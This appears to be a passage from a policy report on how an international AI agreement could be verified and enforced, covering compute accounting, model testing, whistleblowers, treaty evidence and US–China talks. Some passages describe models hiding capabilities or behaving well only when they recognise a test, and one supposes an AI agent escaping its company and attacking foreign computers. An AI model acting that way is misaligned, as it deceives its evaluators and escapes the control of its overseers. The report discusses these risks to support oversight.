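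For stronger evidence, an inspector can repeat part of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the developer probably did what it declared. The inspector needs the developer's model and data for this check, so both sides have to trust the computer it runs on. Researchers still have to make the method hard to fool.

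Inspectors also have to make sure that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. This resembles nuclear accounting:

unexplained compute = estimated total compute − declared compute

Ten thousand H100s working at half their top 8-bit speed for 90 days perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If sensors can measure this only to within 5%, the margin of error is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the draft agreement's training limit. A large data centre that appeared to comply could therefore hide a prohibited training run within that margin.

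Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends coded tasks to random chips. A chip that answers late may be in use for an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could compare the record with the declaration, but only for clusters they already knew about.

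Secure meters inside chips would be more precise. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, then another 4 years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If work started now, that would be sometime between 2032 and 2034. The experts behind the UN board's brief disagreed even more about hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed.

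### What passing a test proves

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that writes working attack software clearly has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the tester may have given it poor instructions or the developer may have trained it to hide what it can do.

The sampling formula also applies to bad behaviour. If a model behaves well in 3,000 random tests, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, it could still fail thousands of times daily. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. If it recognises tests and behaves well only then, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem, just as checking more listed chips does not reveal unlisted ones. According to the British AI Security Institute's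 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using realistic tasks and keeping their questions secret. Confidential computing, a security feature in recent chips, could help keep the questions secret. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and each sees only the result. The UN board warns that a determined state could probably break this protection. Confidential computing also doesn't stop the model itself from recognising a test.

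A test result applies only to the version tested. A digital fingerprint can show whether a model file has changed, and an inspector could re-run a sample of users' requests to check that the company is serving the approved model. Neither check reveals a second model that the company uses only internally. Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products would also miss secret uses such as cyberattacks or disinformation.

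Current evaluations can provide good evidence that a developer ran the required tests and reported the results honestly, but they provide much weaker evidence that the model is safe. A coalition could therefore enforce a testing requirement more reliably than a ban on releasing unsafe models.

### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes are the most practical way to look for secret research, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 people work on a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. With ten people, the chance is less than 10%.

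AI may make whistleblowing less effective. As models take over more research, a secret project needs fewer people who might report it. Interviews have the same weakness, and staff may also lie to protect themselves or their government. Intelligence agencies can search for a project without the host's cooperation, but they may be unable to share their evidence with other members without exposing their sources.

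### Uranium, aircraft, medicines and models

| | What is physical | What is secret | What stays the same between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | The material and the plants that process it | Enrichment technology and any weapons work | The material's physical properties; seals and cameras can show whether anyone moved it |
| Aircraft | The aircraft and its parts | Some design details, though the certifying regulator can examine them | The approved design, until the regulator accepts a change |
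| Medicine factory | Ingredients, machines and finished batches | The manufacturing process, which regulators can see | The approved process, though individual batches can vary |
| Frontier AI | Chips, buildings and power supplies | Model weights, training methods and users' data | The chips, if nobody moves them; a developer can change the model within minutes |

AI chips can be tracked much like nuclear equipment, but models have no close equivalent in the other three industries. A drug inspector who learns a recipe still needs a factory to make the drug, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. AI developers therefore have a better reason than most companies to limit inspectors' access. The findings of a yearly inspection would also mostly apply to versions that the company no longer uses.

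### Is a good chance of detection enough?

Avellar and Grunewald think a check is useful if it makes cheating more expensive, even if some cheats get away with it. The condition for compliance in a chip alliance supports this view. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of detection was enough because the penalties were heavy. Combining methods also helps, since three independent methods that each catch half of all cheats would together catch 87.5%. But methods are rarely fully independent, and a small, well-disguised site with a loyal staff may escape all three.

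Scher and colleagues want nobody to build superintelligence until it can be done safely, so a single undetected project could defeat the agreement. If ten governments each started a secret project and inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each one, there would be a 65% chance that at least one went undetected. Supporters of deterrence can reply that few governments would try at those odds. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might still try, because no penalty could outweigh that gain.

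A trial could measure how well inspectors detect hidden chips. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the checks. Several friendly governments could register their chips and let an independent team hide clusters of different sizes, using dummy servers and false paperwork. Inspectors would not know how many clusters there were, and some areas would contain none, to show how often inspectors raise false alarms. Inspectors would succeed only if they found a cluster before it could finish a training run prohibited by the draft agreement, which would take 1,000 H100s 12 days.

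If inspectors found all 30 clusters hidden in a trial, the organisers could be about 95% confident that inspectors would miss fewer than one in ten similar clusters. That would probably satisfy supporters of deterrence. Showing that inspectors miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 clusters, and even that might not satisfy people who fear a single failure. With 1,000 H100s in each cluster, the smaller trial would need nearly $1 billion worth of chips at 2025 prices, so the organisers would probably have to borrow them.

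The organisers would also need to find out what models the missed clusters could train. If inspectors missed only clusters too small to train a dangerous model, both sides could accept the checks for now. If inspectors missed larger ones, the checks might still deter misuse but could not support a ban that has to work every time. The organisers would have to repeat the trial as training became more efficient, because smaller clusters could then train dangerous models.

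## Would governments join, comply and stay?

Even with good inspectors who can identify cheaters, a coalition still needs governments to join and to act on what the inspectors find. Earlier treaties give some idea of when governments accept burdensome rules and keep to them.

### What treaties have achieved

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. For *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues searched for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries, found 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. The evidence covers 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with one of the researchers.

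In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what they were meant to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that showed promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

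The worst results came from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. They also found signs that treaties work less well when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each compromise weakens the text. The Council of Europe's AI convention contains such compromises, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

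These results are bad news for an AI coalition that relies on openness alone, but the evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests. To compare very different outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues converted each one into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

A treaty's score depends on how precisely researchers could measure its effect as well as how large the effect was. If two treaties each cut pollution by 10 percentage points, but the standard error is 10 points for one and 2 points for the other, their scores are 1 and 5. Security treaties may therefore look worse than they are, because data on secret weapons programmes are scarce, while trade statistics cover most countries for decades. Averages also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, whose members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

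Selection bias is a further problem because countries choose which treaties to join. A treaty can look effective if it attracts countries that would have behaved well anyway, and harmful if it attracts countries whose problems are getting worse. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this bias is real but argue that a treaty can both attract well-behaved countries and change their behavior. The same bias may affect the finding on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep.

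### Easy promises

Governments may keep most of their agreements because they avoid signing difficult ones. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument in reply to scholars who had found that states generally comply with little enforcement. Those scholars blamed most violations on vague texts, weak administrations or events outside a government's control, and preferred advice and technical help to punishment.

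Downs and colleagues compare judging a treaty by how well states comply to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes if it switches to easier music. They therefore look at a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

In one example, two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. Either can gain for a while by cheating, and the other can respond by suspending the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension deters cheating on a 5% cut. But even the threat of permanent cancellation cannot deter cheating on a cut deeper than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut deepens.

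A simplified version shows why this matters for AI. Suppose a country gains G once by cheating and then loses a yearly benefit B for ever. If it values each year at only a fraction δ of the year before, it complies when

G < B × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = B × δ/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, the lost benefits are worth 19 times B, so the threat of expulsion can outweigh a large temptation to cheat. At δ = 0.5, they are worth B. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the contest within a year or two would discount benefits in the 2030s about as heavily, so expulsion would hardly deter it.

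If a coalition reported near-perfect compliance with promises as loose as those in the Paris Declaration, that would be weak evidence that the same governments would keep to the halt Scher and colleagues propose.

Supporters of a halt can reply that fear would make governments more willing to join and comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to everyone in it that a treaty would probably need little enforcement. Even a complete halt would then be what Downs and colleagues call a shallow treaty, because it would require little that frightened governments did not already want. But the argument applies only once political leaders share the fear, and President Trump puts America's lead in AI first.

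### Who does the punishing

Few international bodies can punish anyone directly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that many have to rely on national governments or other institutions for enforcement.

Countries enforce international agreements mostly through their own laws. The United States carried out its promises under the Montreal Protocol by taxing some chemicals and using a system of allowances for others, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. An American company that broke the rules therefore answered to American officials. Countries can also punish outsiders by closing their markets to them, as the EU does when it bans unsafe airlines.

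Damage to a country's reputation works best as a penalty when others act on it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has no treaty and cannot fine a country. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks around the world then examine business with those countries more closely or refuse it. An AI coalition could publish a similar list, but it would need insurers, cloud companies or large customers to act on it.

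The Global Observatory's *How to Design an Effective Plastics Treaty in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025) is more optimistic about mild methods. It argues that a committee with no power to punish can still improve compliance if violations damage a country's reputation, and that members can strengthen a modest treaty later by majority vote. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that oversight alone improves compliance. The plastics negotiators could not test the paper's argument because their August 2025 session ended without a treaty.

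### What the law can already compel

The EU's AI Act also covers foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and they normally have to appoint a representative there. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to the model, and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

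This is more than any international AI body can do, but the Act has large gaps. It exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. It also applies mainly to products that companies sell, so it barely regulates a model that an American laboratory uses only for its own research. A company can avoid many of the duties by not launching a product in Europe.

American law could reach those laboratories directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) describes a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. None of the four was law in early December 2026.

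| Proposal | What it would add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Concerned mainly with release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A discussion draft; most measures would take 18 months to start |
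| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Would not by itself restrain other countries |

The MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act would give the United States a regulator that could refuse approval, which is much of what jurisdictional certification requires. Evaluators inside the companies could also see models before release, which European officials usually cannot. But a regulator that answers only to the US government would not reassure the Chinese government unless outsiders could check its work.

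### Whether the United States would join and stay

The United States could join a formal treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate approved it, or 67 senators if all 100 vote, so a change of policy in the White House would not be enough. President Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because 44 named countries, including the United States and China, must ratify it first.

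A US president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can leave it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved. Other countries would therefore want benefits that arrive early and commitments that Congress has written into law. Notice periods help only a little. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its notice rule, and the twelve months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues could last as long as an entire generation of AI models.

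### Whether China would

China is more willing to join international bodies, as its promotion of WAICO shows, but has not offered to open its AI laboratories to foreign inspectors. It has some experience of intrusive checks. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and international inspectors visit its chemical plants. It also makes companies pass a government security review before they offer chatbots to the public, though much of that review concerns political content.

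China would struggle to meet a treaty requirement for an independent regulator, because its agencies answer to the Communist Party. Local officials might also protect a company that brings their city jobs and investment. Foreign governments would find technical competence more useful than independence, along with results they could check themselves, such as chip records and repeated training runs. In return, China would probably want relief from American chip controls, which is the concession the United States least wants to make.

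### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US and China made their most concrete commitment on 26 September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington. Both governments said in written statements that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and they scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

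US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that either side should be able to use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that President Xi promoted cooperation on AI before he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what is known about the results comes from what each side said afterwards. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said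 the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

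An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers. But the channel would work only if both sides answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments could make the new channel more reliable by naming the officials responsible, listing the incidents that require a warning and holding regular drills.

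### A coalition without either

Governments have made rules without the great powers before. Canada led the negotiations for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which took about 14 months. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but legal trade in the mines almost stopped. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland to decide that they might need mines against a neighbour that had never accepted the ban. All five had left the treaty by February 2026. An AI coalition could lose members in the same way if they had given up a military capability that a hostile country outside it kept.

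The coalition's strongest leverage would be chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the mirrors in those machines come from Germany. Japan supplies other essential machines and chemicals, and South Korea supplies most of the specialised memory in AI chips. If these countries refused to sell or maintain equipment, they could slow the expansion of chip production in the United States and China, but they could do little about chips already in data centres. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML's machines use light sources made in San Diego and several of these countries depend on American military protection.

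Access to the coalition's markets would be a stronger incentive to follow modest rules than demanding ones. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year from customers in member countries. It would spend $50 million on required tests to keep that income. But if the coalition told it to delay every new model worldwide by six months, the developer might lose more than $4 billion to its rivals and would do better to leave those markets. A coalition of customer countries could therefore get developers to run tests and report incidents, but probably not to pause.

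Members could also offer researchers visas, computing power and grants, but could not stop researchers from moving to California for more money. Public testing may be a better investment. Britain's AI Security Institute already examines leading American models, and other members could pay for more testers and publish warnings that customers everywhere would read. But developers give the institute early access voluntarily, and if they stopped, it could test only what the public can use.

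Even with so little of the world's computing power, such a coalition could make AI safer for its own citizens and have a tested set of rules ready for the United States or China to adopt. But it could not detect or stop a secret training run in either country.

### Slow treaties and short forecasts

Most of the older regimes took decades to get from a first proposal or agreement to routine checks. The last column shows when an AI regime would be ready if governments started in January 2027 and took as long.

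| Regime | Start | Working checks | Years | Same pace from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Baruch Plan, 1946 | First inspections, 1962; comprehensive ones from about 1972 | 16; 26 | 2043; 2053 |
| Aviation audits | Chicago Convention, 1944 | Mandatory audits, 1999 | 55 | 2082 |
| US–EU recognition of medicine inspections | Agreement, 1998 | All EU inspectorates recognised, 2019 | 21 | 2048 |
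| US–Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles | American proposal, 1981 | First inspections, 1988 | 7 | 2034 |
| Financial Action Task Force | G7 decision, 1989 | First reviews of members, 1991 | 2 | 2029 |

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If the AI Futures Project is right, even the fastest regime in the table would be too slow. If Erdil is right, there is time for something like the missile treaty, but not for a repeat of nuclear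 safeguards.

Some regimes in the table took longer than they had to. The governments that founded ICAO in 1944 did not ask it to audit them. Once its members wanted audits, they moved from a voluntary programme in 1996 to a mandatory one three years later. Cold War politics delayed nuclear inspections more than any technical problem did. The Financial Action Task Force was quick because it began with only 16 members, which sent experts to review one another instead of waiting for a treaty.

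### What a crisis can speed up

Supporters of a coalition also reply that governments can move much faster once they are frightened. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but governments agreed on no international limits for a decade. In May 1985, British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Industry resistance collapsed within two years, according to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

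Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that designing institutions is worthwhile before the politics change. He points to the naval arms race after the First World War, which stopped in 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The ozone talks are a partial counterexample, because governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna two months before the British researchers published. The convention contained no limits, but it gave diplomats a forum and a procedure for adding them. AI has nothing as developed, and Chatham House judges that no existing international institution looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis.

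The ozone hole was also an unusually easy crisis for governments to cooperate on. It developed slowly enough for negotiation, no country could blame it on an enemy, and the largest chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes for CFCs. An AI disaster could look like an attack and lead governments to speed up their own projects and hide them better. That is a reason for governments to agree on how to report and investigate accidents before any of them has one to explain.
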